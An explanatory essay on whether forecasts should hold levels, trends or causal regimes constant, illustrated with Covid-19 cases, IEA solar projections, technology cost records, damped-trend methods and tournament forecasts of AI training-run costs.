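# Assuming that levels, trends or causal regimes persist in AI forecasting

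## Three things a forecaster can hold constant

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) start from records of the past, such as AI systems' test scores, the money companies spend on training them, or the yearly growth of the world economy. A forecaster then has to assume that something in the record will persist. People often call this "business as usual", a phrase that covers at least three different assumptions. A forecaster can expect a quantity to stay where it is, to keep changing at its present pace, or to keep responding to its causes in the same way.

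Suppose the best AI system scored 40% on a test last year and 60% this year. If the score persists, next year's will be 60%. If the yearly gain persists, next year's will be 80%, and the forecast for the third year will be 120%, which is impossible. A forecaster who wants to hold the causes constant must first say what they are. Perhaps the gain came from training each new system on twice as much text as the one before. If the supply of text then runs out, the score will stall even if the link between text and scores stays the same.

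### Levels, trends and regimes

Write y for the latest value of a quantity and h for the number of periods (days, years) between now and the date of the forecast. Level persistence is the assumption that the quantity stays at its latest value:

forecast for h periods ahead = y

This is also known as a no-change forecast. For events, it means that something that has never happened will go on not happening.

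Trend persistence is the assumption that the quantity keeps changing at its recent rate, and it comes in two versions. A linear trend adds the same amount d every period, while an exponential trend adds the same percentage g:

linear forecast = y + d × h

exponential forecast = y × (1 + g)^h

Over short spans, it hardly matters whether a forecaster holds the yearly gain or the percentage growth rate constant. A quantity that starts at 100 reaches 150 after five years if it gains 10 a year and 161 if it grows 10% a year. After thirty years, the two forecasts are 400 and 1,745.

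Regime persistence is the assumption that the causes linking inputs to outcomes stay the same. The forecaster needs a model of those causes, holds its numerical parameters constant, and uses it to calculate the level and trend. The resulting forecast may stay flat, change steeply or collapse.

Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches a forecasting course at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the first two assumptions in his lecture notes, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*. The names come from calculus, where the crudest approximation to a curve near some point is a constant (zeroth order) and the next crudest is a straight line (first order). A zeroth-order forecast assumes that the world stays roughly constant. In Steinhardt's example, a student adds up the problems in a homework assignment and expects to need seven hours, although each of the last three assignments took between 12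 and 16. The student would do better to ignore the details and predict that this assignment will take about as long as the last one. In slides with the same title, Steinhardt (2025) gives two first-order forecasts. One assumes that the amount of change tomorrow will equal today's, and the other assumes that the percentage growth will.

Zeroth-order forecasts can do well even where people expect upheaval. Steinhardt asks students to predict how many people the United States deported in 2018, under Donald Trump, from the yearly figures for 2001 to 2016. The 2016 figure was 332,227 and the answer was 337,287, less than 2% higher. A forecaster who extended the decline since the 2013 peak, about 8% a year, would have predicted 279,000, which was 17% too low. Accuracy also depends on which past years the forecast uses. Steinhardt's rule of thumb is to average the last three to five cases rather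 than repeat the latest one, and the five-year average of 382,000 was 13% too high. He also warns that the same method would have done worse for border arrests, which have often changed quickly. For such statistics, he advises looking at how volatile they have been and how much direct power the government has over them.

A forecaster who assumes that a trend will persist must also choose which period to take the growth rate from. Steinhardt's AI example is the amount of computation in the largest AI experiments. His lecture notes put its growth at about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018. In a footnote added later, he compares the record holders of two successive years, the language models Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, and finds a doubling. The 2025 slides, with data from 2012 to 2023, give 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of five. Assuming that the trend persists for five years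 therefore gives a forecast of 100,000-fold, 32-fold or about 3,000-fold growth, depending on which rate is used.

Most fast trends also reach a limit. Steinhardt estimates that tenfold annual growth could last only six or seven years before one experiment cost as much as the world's whole hardware budget. He suggests using an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens, where the ceiling is obvious, as with test scores that cannot exceed 100%. In other cases, he thinks growth more often continues at a slower pace. This is the idea behind the damped trend, a forecast that shrinks growth each period and so lies between level and trend persistence. He also says most people underestimate how long trends last, though this is his impression from experience and he offers no data for it.

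### Why a fitted trend can fail

A limit is one reason for a trend to break. Another is that the people whose behaviour produced it change what they do. Economists had this argument in the 1970s, about large statistical models that governments used both to forecast the next few quarters and to work out what a new policy would do. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that success at the first task is no evidence of ability at the second. The models had the form

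y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x stands for outside forces including government policy, e for random shocks, and θ for the parameters, which economists estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, they put new values of x into the equation and left θ unchanged. But θ sums up the decisions of households and firms that look ahead. If they understand that policy has changed, they make different decisions, and θ changes.

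Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low and output high when inflation is high. He imagines sellers who see the price of their own product rise but cannot tell at once whether demand for it has grown or prices in general have risen. They guess that it is partly each, so they produce more whenever prices rise faster than they expected. Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years, sellers expect 2%, and each percentage point above that raises output by half a percent. In years when inflation happened to be 4%, output was therefore 1% above normal. An economist who fits a line to this record could conclude that a government can permanently raise output by 1% if it accepts 4% inflation. The line describes the past accurately, but it depends on sellers expecting 2%. Once the policy leads them to expect 4%, inflation at that rate no longer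 surprises them and output returns to normal.

The errors can be large. Lucas reworked a respected estimate of how much a tax credit raises business investment. The estimate was based on the assumption that firms treat every credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to lapse will hurry to buy while it lasts. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, he calculated an effect about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though he thought a more realistic treatment of delays would lower this somewhat.

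Fitted relationships can still forecast well in the short run, and Lucas praised the forecasters of his day. He attributed their success to ignoring data from before 1947, refitting their equations often and adjusting them by the size of recent errors. In effect, they were tracking θ as it drifted. This helps with forecasts for the next quarter, but not for the next decade. Lucas still thought regime persistence could be a useful assumption. He thought economists could assess a tax rule well if it was stable and firms understood it, because they could then model the firms' expectations too. He rejected holding constant a parameter that depends on the thing about to change.

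The same objection applies to trends in AI. The growth of computation in the largest experiments results from decisions by a few companies, based on what their last round of spending brought in and what they expect from the next. A curve fitted to past spending reflects those expectations. The curve may hold for years, and a forecaster can't use Lucas's argument to predict when it would break.

### Covid-19 in early 2020

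The first months of the Covid-19 pandemic are a good test because the assumptions gave such different answers and the outcome is known. Steinhardt's figures are a few hundred cases at the start and a doubling about every 4.5 days. If the starting count is 300, level persistence predicts 300 cases on every later date. If the last doubling took the count from 150 to 300, a linear trend adds another 150 cases every 4.5 days. An exponential trend keeps doubling, or growing by about 17% a day.

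| Days ahead | Doublings | Level persistence | Linear trend | Exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 22.5 | 5 | 300 | 1,050 | 9,600 |
| 45 | 10 | 300 | 1,800 | 307,200 |
| 67.5 | 15 | 300 | 2,550 | 9.8 million |
| 90 | 20 | 300 | 3,300 | 315 million |
| 112.5 | 25 | 300 | 4,050 | 10.1 billion |

The world had about 7.8 billion people, so the exponential forecast reaches everyone after about 111 days, just before the twenty-fifth doubling. Steinhardt's figure of four months comes from this calculation.

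A forecaster who assumes regime persistence needs a model of how the disease spreads. The simplest textbook model sorts people into those who can still catch it, those who have it and those who have recovered, and assumes that an infected person meets others at a constant rate. If people stay infectious for ten days, a doubling time of 4.5 days implies that each infected person infects about 2.5 others at first. As more people recover, more of those meetings are with someone who is already immune, so growth slows, and the epidemic ends after infecting about nine people in ten. The exponential trend ends even though the causes in the model never change. This forecast and the exponential one are almost the same for the first three months, however, because nearly everyone can still catch the disease.

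Level persistence held for a while in some places. In the United Kingdom, confirmed cases were stable until 23 February. According to Steinhardt's notes, a linear trend fitted to the ten days up to 25 February would have added 0.002 cases per million people every day, or about one case a week for the whole country. The exponential trend fitted poorly there until late February, then much better until the middle of March. For all countries outside China together, it fitted well for longer, from mid-February to the end of March. Six weeks of doubling every 4.5 days multiplies cases by about 645. Anyone planning for April needed the exponential forecast, because one that assumed a constant level would have been disastrously low.

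Then growth slowed, as governments closed schools and shops and many people stayed at home whether or not they had to. By the end of the four months, confirmed cases worldwide were in the millions, so the forecast of 300 was too low by a factor of many thousands and the forecast of "everyone" was too high by a factor of hundreds. The textbook model failed along with the exponential trend. In that model, growth slows as people become immune, but only a small share of the world had been infected when growth actually slowed. It slowed because people met less often, and the model held the rate of contact constant. Lucas's objection therefore applies to forecasts of infections as it does to forecasts of prices. A modeller could answer it by making contact fall as deaths rise, and holding that response constant instead, but in February 2020 nobody had the data to estimate the response.

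### The label depends on the variable

Whether a forecast counts as level or trend persistence depends on which quantity the forecaster uses. If an economy has grown by 3% a year and continues to do so, its output shows trend persistence, multiplying 19-fold in a century, while its growth rate shows level persistence because it stays at 3%. One economist may describe this forecast as "no change" and another as "extrapolating an exponential", even though they agree on every number. Few people would call it cautious to apply level persistence to output instead, since that means forecasting that growth drops from 3% to zero at once and stays there.

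Saying that a forecast assumes no change is ambiguous unless we specify what stays the same. Steinhardt points out that in February 2020 a person could have assumed that the world in general would look the same in April, that the number of free intensive-care beds would stay the same, or that the number of Covid-19 cases would. Most people would have rejected the third assumption if asked, but they acted on the first, which amounted to nearly the same assumption. Extrapolating a trend didn't help people who chose the wrong variable. The number of free beds had barely changed by late February, so a first-order forecast of beds predicted little change, while the case count was the only series that already showed the change.

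Forecasts of different variables can also contradict each other. A first-order forecast of Covid cases was incompatible with a zeroth-order forecast of lockdowns, and the first-order forecast was right. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that rate the company would account for more than half of the US economy by 2035. Here Steinhardt would rather trust the forecast that the economy stays roughly as it is. He leaves it to his students to find a general rule for such conflicts. Only government decisions kept the number of lockdowns near zero, and governments can change their minds in a week. For Tesla to become more than half of the economy, however, most other industries would have to shrink. It therefore seems sensible to ask which of the two series would be harder to move off its forecast path, though answering that takes a judgement about causes, which can't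 be read from the series themselves.

### Base rates and the forecasting tournament

Many questions about AI concern events that have never happened, such as human extinction. Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in past cases they judge similar. Using a base rate holds that frequency constant. If an event has a probability p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Bridget Williams describes how teams of forecasters used this approach for epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods. The teams most often put the historical rate at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, that gives a 21% to 24% chance, which is about what several teams wrote down.

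Choosing which cases to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. The same forecasters disagreed about which centuries to include. For biological weapons, they disagreed about whether to count attempts and suspected attacks or only confirmed attacks, and most counted only events that would have met the terms of the question. This gave a base rate of zero for most of the weapons questions, which is the form level persistence takes when forecasting an event. Counting a wider set of cases from the same history would have given a positive rate and a different forecast.

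These forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the largest collection of forecasts on such questions and the source of many commonly quoted figures about AI risk. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The name comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). The XPT's superforecasters had earned the label in that contest or in later short-run tournaments. The domain experts studied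 AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and related subjects. The institute found them partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so they do not represent their fields.

Published accounts disagree about the size of the groups. Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The first count must be right, because Williams also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey at the start.

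Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next the organisers merged the teams, and finally each merged team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage. Everyone had to answer questions on catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, as well as a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as the cost of the largest AI experiment. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, the institute paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for predicting what other participants would say. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability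 forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group persuaded the other much in four months.

The superforecasters' record consists of questions that resolved within about two years. Over that span, a no-change forecast and a short extrapolation are both often hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) used mechanical versions of these two rules as its benchmarks for human accuracy on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve.

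## Solar power and other technologies with long cost records

Two years is too short to show which assumption does better over a decade. Technologies that have long been on the market allow a longer test, and solar power is the best-known case. The annual *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projects how many gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity the world will add. A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt.

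### Two decades of solar projections

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, charted the projections from 13 editions against actual installations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017) quotes his finding that every edition since 2002 had assumed the sector "would hardly grow or even contract". The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, found the chart puzzling. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that yearly additions would stay at about that level. This assumes level persistence in yearly additions, which is equivalent to a linear trend in total capacity.

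The International Energy Agency's 2010 *World Energy Outlook* projected that total solar capacity would reach 180 GW in 2024. Capacity reached that level in January 2015, according to a study described in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. In early 2016, the agency projected additions of about 50 GW a year, with growth levelling off from 2017, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). The main scenario in the 2018 *Outlook* was lower than a forecast that annual additions would stay constant. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that it had additions falling steadily, to 90 GW a year by 2035. The agency's latest count of additions in 2025 is 634 GW, according to Øvrebø (2026), *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*.

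The projection of 50 GW was therefore too low by a factor of almost 13 after a decade. Growth of 29% a year from 50 GW would have matched the 2025 figure. If we measure errors as ratios, any constant growth rate between zero and 66% would have come closer than the flat projection. Organisations count installations differently, and pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) gives a higher figure from the trade association SolarPower Europe, but such differences are small compared with the projection's error.

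The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar* (2025) reports that the agency's director, Fatih Birol, repeated this when he presented the 2025 edition. The New Policies Scenario, the source of the flat lines on Hoekstra's chart, shows what would follow from policies that governments had already adopted or announced. If governments later do more, the scenario's condition no longer holds, so a different outcome does not mean the scenario failed. The agency is in effect claiming to assume regime persistence, with policy held constant.

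That is a reasonable defence, but it explains only part of the gap. The agency's five-year outlook, which it does call a forecast, was also too low. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years* reports that the agency raised its expected growth in renewable capacity by that amount. Companies that sell forecasts to investors made similar errors, though they had not committed to holding policy fixed. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 GW of new solar in 2021, which it later raised to 160 to 209 GW. Wood Mackenzie, another research company, expected yearly installations to stay at or below 125 GW through 2024. The agency's methods worked better for quantities that change slowly. An academic review of the editions from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that the projections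 of total energy demand were largely accurate and those of solar power were far too low.

The trend broke in 2026. The IEA now expects the world to install 547 GW this year, 14% less than in 2025 and the first fall in more than a decade. Additions had grown by about 12% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Extending that growth would have given a forecast of 710 GW, which is 30% too high, and repeating the 2025 figure would have been 16% too high. The best forecast so far is a flat one from the IEA itself. The Current Policies Scenario in the 2025 edition had additions staying near 540 GW a year until 2035, as Mercom India's *Global Renewable Capacity to Reach 4,600 GW by 2030* notes. Analysts with current data did no better than the simple rules. BloombergNEF still expected 649 GW in August, then cut its forecast to 556 GW in November.

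The main cause was a policy change in China, which installed more than 60% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. From June of that year, new Chinese projects no longer received a fixed price for their power and had to compete for contracts. Developers rushed to finish projects before the change, so some of the record growth in 2025 was capacity that would otherwise have been installed in 2026. Lucas described the same behaviour in firms that hurry to use a tax credit before it lapses. The agency expects growth to resume in 2027, but slowly. Its newest forecast, reported in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026), averages about 600 GW a year from 2026 to 2031, again close to the present level.

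### Costs as a random walk with drift

Installations depend on policy, which can change in a month. Costs have followed steadier paths, though these differ widely between technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three energy sources. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and its price has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, so a no-change forecast would have done well. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive. The price of solar modules, the panels without the rest of the power plant, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

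Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far such trends can be trusted. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that every year it changes by an average amount μ and by a random amount on top:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + noise

A constant change in the logarithm is a constant percentage change in the cost. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year. The forecast is therefore the exponential form of trend persistence:

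log cost h years ahead = latest log cost + μ × h

The estimate of μ is the average of the yearly changes over the last m years, and the forecast always starts from the latest cost. Drawing a straight line through the whole record instead assumes that a cost that has strayed from the line will soon return to it. In a random walk, a year of unusually high costs shifts the whole future path upwards.

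They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They tested the method by hindcasting, which means picking a past year and using only data from before it to predict the years that followed. Each forecast used the five latest yearly changes. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

The model also implies how large the errors should be. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly noise, then

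expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The term h accounts for random shocks, which accumulate each year. The term h²/m accounts for error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with every year of extrapolation and shrinks with a longer record. The remaining fraction corrects for estimating K from few observations. With a record of five yearly changes, the typical error is about 1.5 times K after one year, 4.5 times K after five and 14 times K after twenty.

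The actual errors grew with the horizon in about this way, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula predicts. Shocks were correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond accounted for this with a single correlation parameter for all the technologies, the model matched the errors at nearly every horizon. They chose the parameter to get this match, so the test is weaker than one with a value fixed in advance. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though few records were long enough to check.

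Their solar example shows how wide the resulting error bands are. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and 33 yearly changes gave μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. For 2030, h is 17:

1. The drift lowers the logarithm by 1.7, which multiplies the price by 0.18. The central forecast is about $0.15.
2. The term h + h²/m is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8. The correlation between shocks raises this to 47.4.
3. Multiplying by K² gives 1.07, and the square root is 1.03. One standard deviation in the logarithm is therefore a factor of 2.8 in the price.
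4. The band of one standard deviation runs from $0.05 to $0.42, and the 95% band from $0.02 to $1.18.

The no-change forecast of $0.82 lies inside the wider band, but under the model the price has only about a 5% chance of being that high or higher in 2030. Costs have kept falling since the forecast. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reports that the full cost of building large solar plants fell 88% between 2010 and 2025, or about 13% a year. That figure covers whole plants and starts three years before the forecast, so it is only a rough check.

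Farmer and Lafond make no claim about why costs fall. A forecaster who prefers to assume that a causal regime persists can use Wright's law, which states that cost drops by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) backtested Wright's law and found it only slightly more accurate than extrapolation over time, which the paper calls Moore's law. The two methods' errors were usually similar in size and direction. This is expected when production grows exponentially, because cumulative production then doubles at regular intervals.

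The two laws would give different forecasts if annual solar additions stayed flat. The world had about 2,800 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2025, so adding another 547 GW would increase it by 20%. If additions remained near 550 GW a year, the increase in 2035 would be only 7%. Under Wright's law, costs would then fall correspondingly more slowly, whereas an extrapolation over time would predict no slowdown.

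### Expert forecasts of the same costs

Most technology forecasts come from asking specialists. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether specialists know something that isn't in the cost record. For six energy technologies, they collected past expert elicitations, which are structured surveys in which specialists give a range of probabilities for a future cost. They also used Moore's law and Wright's law to produce forecasts from the data available in various earlier years, and compared both kinds of forecast with the costs observed in 2019.

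The models' central forecasts were closer to the 2019 cost than the experts' were, and the models' ranges captured it more often. The experts were also generally more confident about 2030, giving narrower ranges than the models. But every method, including trend extrapolation, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

Six technologies and one target year are not much evidence, especially as costs in the energy sector tend to move together. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the study, makes the same caveat and calls for more research. Experts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Adjusting those forecasts on the assumption that experts are too pessimistic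 about technology would have made them worse.

### Damping the trend

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, turned the damped trend into a method that a computer can apply to thousands of series. It keeps two running estimates, the current level S and the current trend T, and adds a damping factor φ (phi), which is the share of the growth that survives from each period to the next:

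forecast h periods ahead = S + T × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

Suppose S is 100, T is 10 and φ is 0.8. The first period adds 8, the second 6.4 and the third 5.1, so the forecasts are 108, 114.4 and 119.5. They approach 140 but never reach it. A linear trend would reach 140 in the fourth period and 200 in the tenth. The forecast is flat when φ is 0, linear when φ is 1 and exponential when φ is above 1. Gardner and McKenzie considered exponential growth "probably a dangerous option" for an automatic system.

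When a new figure arrives, the method updates both estimates. The new level is a weighted average of the new figure and its forecast. If the figure is 112, the forecast was 108 and the weights are equal, S becomes 110. The new trend is a weighted average of the latest change in the level, here 10, and the old trend after damping, here 8. With equal weights, T becomes 9. The computer chooses the weights and φ that would have minimized the squared errors of past forecasts made one period ahead. The method therefore damps an erratic trend heavily and may not damp a steady one at all.

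Gardner and McKenzie tested this on data from the first M competition, a contest between forecasting methods whose results the statistician Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues published in 1982. The data contained 1,001 series, mostly on company sales, industries, national economies and populations. The organisers held back the last six figures of each yearly series, eight of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series. The table gives the average error in per cent.

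| Periods ahead | Linear trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 17.9 |
| 12 | 19.9 | 16.7 |
| 18 | 24.8 | 21.7 |

Damping made almost no difference at short horizons and helped more at longer ones, because linear trends tended to overshoot. But the results for 12 and 18 periods come only from monthly series, so those horizons are just a year and a year and a half. Gardner and McKenzie also looked separately at a sample of 111 series. In the quarterly and monthly series, trends were erratic, and the fitted method damped them more than 70% of the time and gained accuracy. Most of the yearly series had strong trends, and the method damped only about one in five of the yearly series and did about as well as the linear trend over a six-year horizon.

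Another entrant, Rudolf Lewandowski's commercial system, damped the trend in every series. Its median error was low, but it made some extremely large errors, and its forecasts were far too low for series with strong trends. The competition therefore supports damping unreliable trends, but not every trend.

Later work confirmed that the method is hard to improve on. *Why the damped trend works* shows that fitting it in effect automatically chooses among simpler methods, ranging from a random walk without drift, which forecasts no change, to a full trend. Its examples come from the third contest, the M3 competition of 2000. *Automatic method selection in exponential smoothing* reports that attempts to choose a separate method for each series have not improved accuracy on average.

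This evidence doesn't settle how to forecast exponential growth. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts extend exponential trends, so they assume much more persistence than anything in the table. Farmer and Lafond found a slight slowdown after 11 years, which suggests that mild damping might have helped at long horizons. But the underestimates that Meng and colleagues found suggest that it would have hurt for recent energy technologies.

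### What carries over to AI

The technologies in these records are partly selected for success. Products that never reached a market leave no long series of prices, and Farmer and Lafond dropped another 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize. They applied this filter to each full record, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have done, because it requires knowing which technologies later improved. They report that leaving out various parts of the data did not change their basic results, but their test still measures how well trends persist among technologies that did improve, and predicting whether a new one will improve is harder. Forecasts written down in advance avoid this selection problem, and the XPT included some on hydrogen and carbon capture.

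The sample also consists mostly of products whose costs fell slowly. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and their costs typically fell by between 1% and 12% a year. The technologies most similar to AI in the data are transistors, memory chips and hard drives, whose μ lies between −0.45 and −0.58. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with K about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the rate of improvement. If μ is −0.5, K is about 0.4, and a five-year forecast based on ten years of data will typically miss by a factor of three or more. The trend implies a twelvefold fall in cost over those five years, so the forecast would still usually beat one that assumes no change.

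Cost per watt is also an unusually good unit, because a watt of capacity is the same quantity now as it was in 1980. Farmer and Lafond admit that television sets are harder to compare over time, since a set today is a much better product than one from the 1950s. AI test scores are harder still, because a gain of ten points on one test has no fixed relation to a gain of ten points on another, and researchers replace tests once systems score near the maximum.

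Even a perfect cost forecast doesn't predict what people will do with the cheaper product. After its price had fallen more than two-thousandfold, solar power supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Installations then fell in 2026 because of rules about who pays for the power, and BloombergNEF also points to grids that cannot take all the electricity on sunny days. Forecasters can use the methods tested on these records to estimate what a unit of computation will cost in 2030. To forecast how many jobs AI will replace, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, they would also need a model of how companies and governments respond to cheap computation, and they can't test such a model on the cost records.

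## The cost of the largest AI training runs

Developers train an AI model by running a learning program over large amounts of data, often on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. In question 46 of the XPT, participants forecast what the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million.

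*XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared these answers with an extrapolation by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. Epoch estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost about $60 million and assumed that spending would then grow by 34% to 91.4% a year. The superforecasters' answers implied growth of 6.4% to 11% a year.

### Carrying the forecasts to 2030

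Hadshar inferred the superforecasters' growth rates from their forecasts for 2024 and 2050. Each person gave a central figure and a range. A smooth path between the low ends of the ranges rises by 6.4% a year, and one between the high ends rises by 11%. The experts' equivalent rates are 5.7% and 19.5%. The samples were small, with about 30 superforecasters and 14 to 19 experts, and about a third of the experts specialised in neither AI nor existential risk in general.

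The table carries these rates forward, along with some alternatives.

| Growth assumption | Starting cost | Growth per year | Cost in 2025 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level persistence | $60m in 2023 | 0% | $60m | $60m |
| Superforecasters | $35m in 2024 | 6.4% to 11% | $37m to $39m | $51m to $65m |
| Superforecasters' growth, Epoch's start | $60m in 2023 | 6.4% to 11% | $68m to $74m | $93m to $125m |
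| Experts | $60m in 2024 | 5.7% to 19.5% | $63m to $72m | $84m to $175m |
| Epoch's default range | $60m in 2023 | 34% to 91.4% | $108m to $220m | $465m to $5.6bn |
| Trend since 2016 | $60m in 2023 | 140% | $346m | $28bn |
| Trend from 2009 to 2022 | $60m in 2023 | 209% | $573m | $160bn |

In 2030, the gap between the superforecasters' range and Epoch's is at least $400 million and at most about $5.6 billion. Starting the superforecasters' projections from Epoch's starting point less than doubles their figures, so most of the gap comes from the difference in growth rates.

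Epoch's default range was far below the past trend. Epoch took the range from a 2023 study by Ben Cottier, but Hadshar also reports that Cottier found costs had roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022 (0.49 orders of magnitude a year). In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Extending these two trends gives the last two rows of the table. Fortune (2024) published an Epoch projection in which the hardware cost of the most expensive models reaches $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, called that line "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". A forecaster who assumes that "the trend" persists can therefore predict a cost anywhere from half a billion dollars to $160 billion, depending on the period they use and how much slowing they build in.

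The superforecasters expected costs to rise. Their median forecast for 2030 was about $100 million, well above the $51 million to $65 million in the table, and their median for 2050 was about $300 million. These medians imply growth of 19% a year from 2024 to 2030 and less than 6% a year after that, which is a very heavily damped trend. Even the high end of their range for 2050 was about $1 billion.

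### The teams' reasons

In the summary of its discussion, one XPT team described the main disagreement on question 46 as a choice between two methods. The lower estimates, including the team's median, were based on the cost of current projects "with a modest multiplier". The higher ones used the approach of Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, who had asked how much companies and governments might be willing to pay for a very valuable AI system.

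The lower method is close to level persistence, and it only works if the forecaster knows the present level, which developers seldom publish. One team thought costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, because AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, a language model from 2022, had cost about the same. But Epoch later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had cost $4.6 million in 2020. If Epoch's estimate is right, costs had risen about tenfold in two years, and the superforecasters' forecast for 2024 was already too low when they submitted it.

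Other researchers gave a reason to expect growth to stop. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. One team cited a calculation that at this rate a single run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets. The team also noticed that growth had already fallen behind this trend, which would have required the largest experiment of 2021 to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, had likewise concluded that the rate OpenAI reported could not last long.

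This argument gives a reason to doubt the trend, and it was correct about tenfold growth. But it does little to support a forecast of $35 million, because $200 billion is more than 5,000 times as much. If costs had tripled every year from $10 million in 2022, they would not have reached $200 billion until about 2031. A forecaster who accepted the argument about budgets could still have expected most of a decade of fast growth.

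The argument about data has a similar weakness. In 2022, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published results from its language model Chinchilla suggesting that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. One team inferred that there was not enough text for models with more than about 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla. But the results also meant that a model of a given size should train on more text, which raises its cost. A forecaster on another team pointed out that video and other kinds of data could still expand.

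Several teams expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth in model size. Chips had already been getting cheaper while, as Cottier found, costs tripled every year, so companies had evidently responded to lower prices by buying much more computation. Forecasters also mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google, the difficulty of running one experiment for more than a few months, and the possibility that the recent spending was "just researchers showing off". As reasons for costs to keep rising, they cited competition between rich companies, a possible government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and an economic boom driven by AI.

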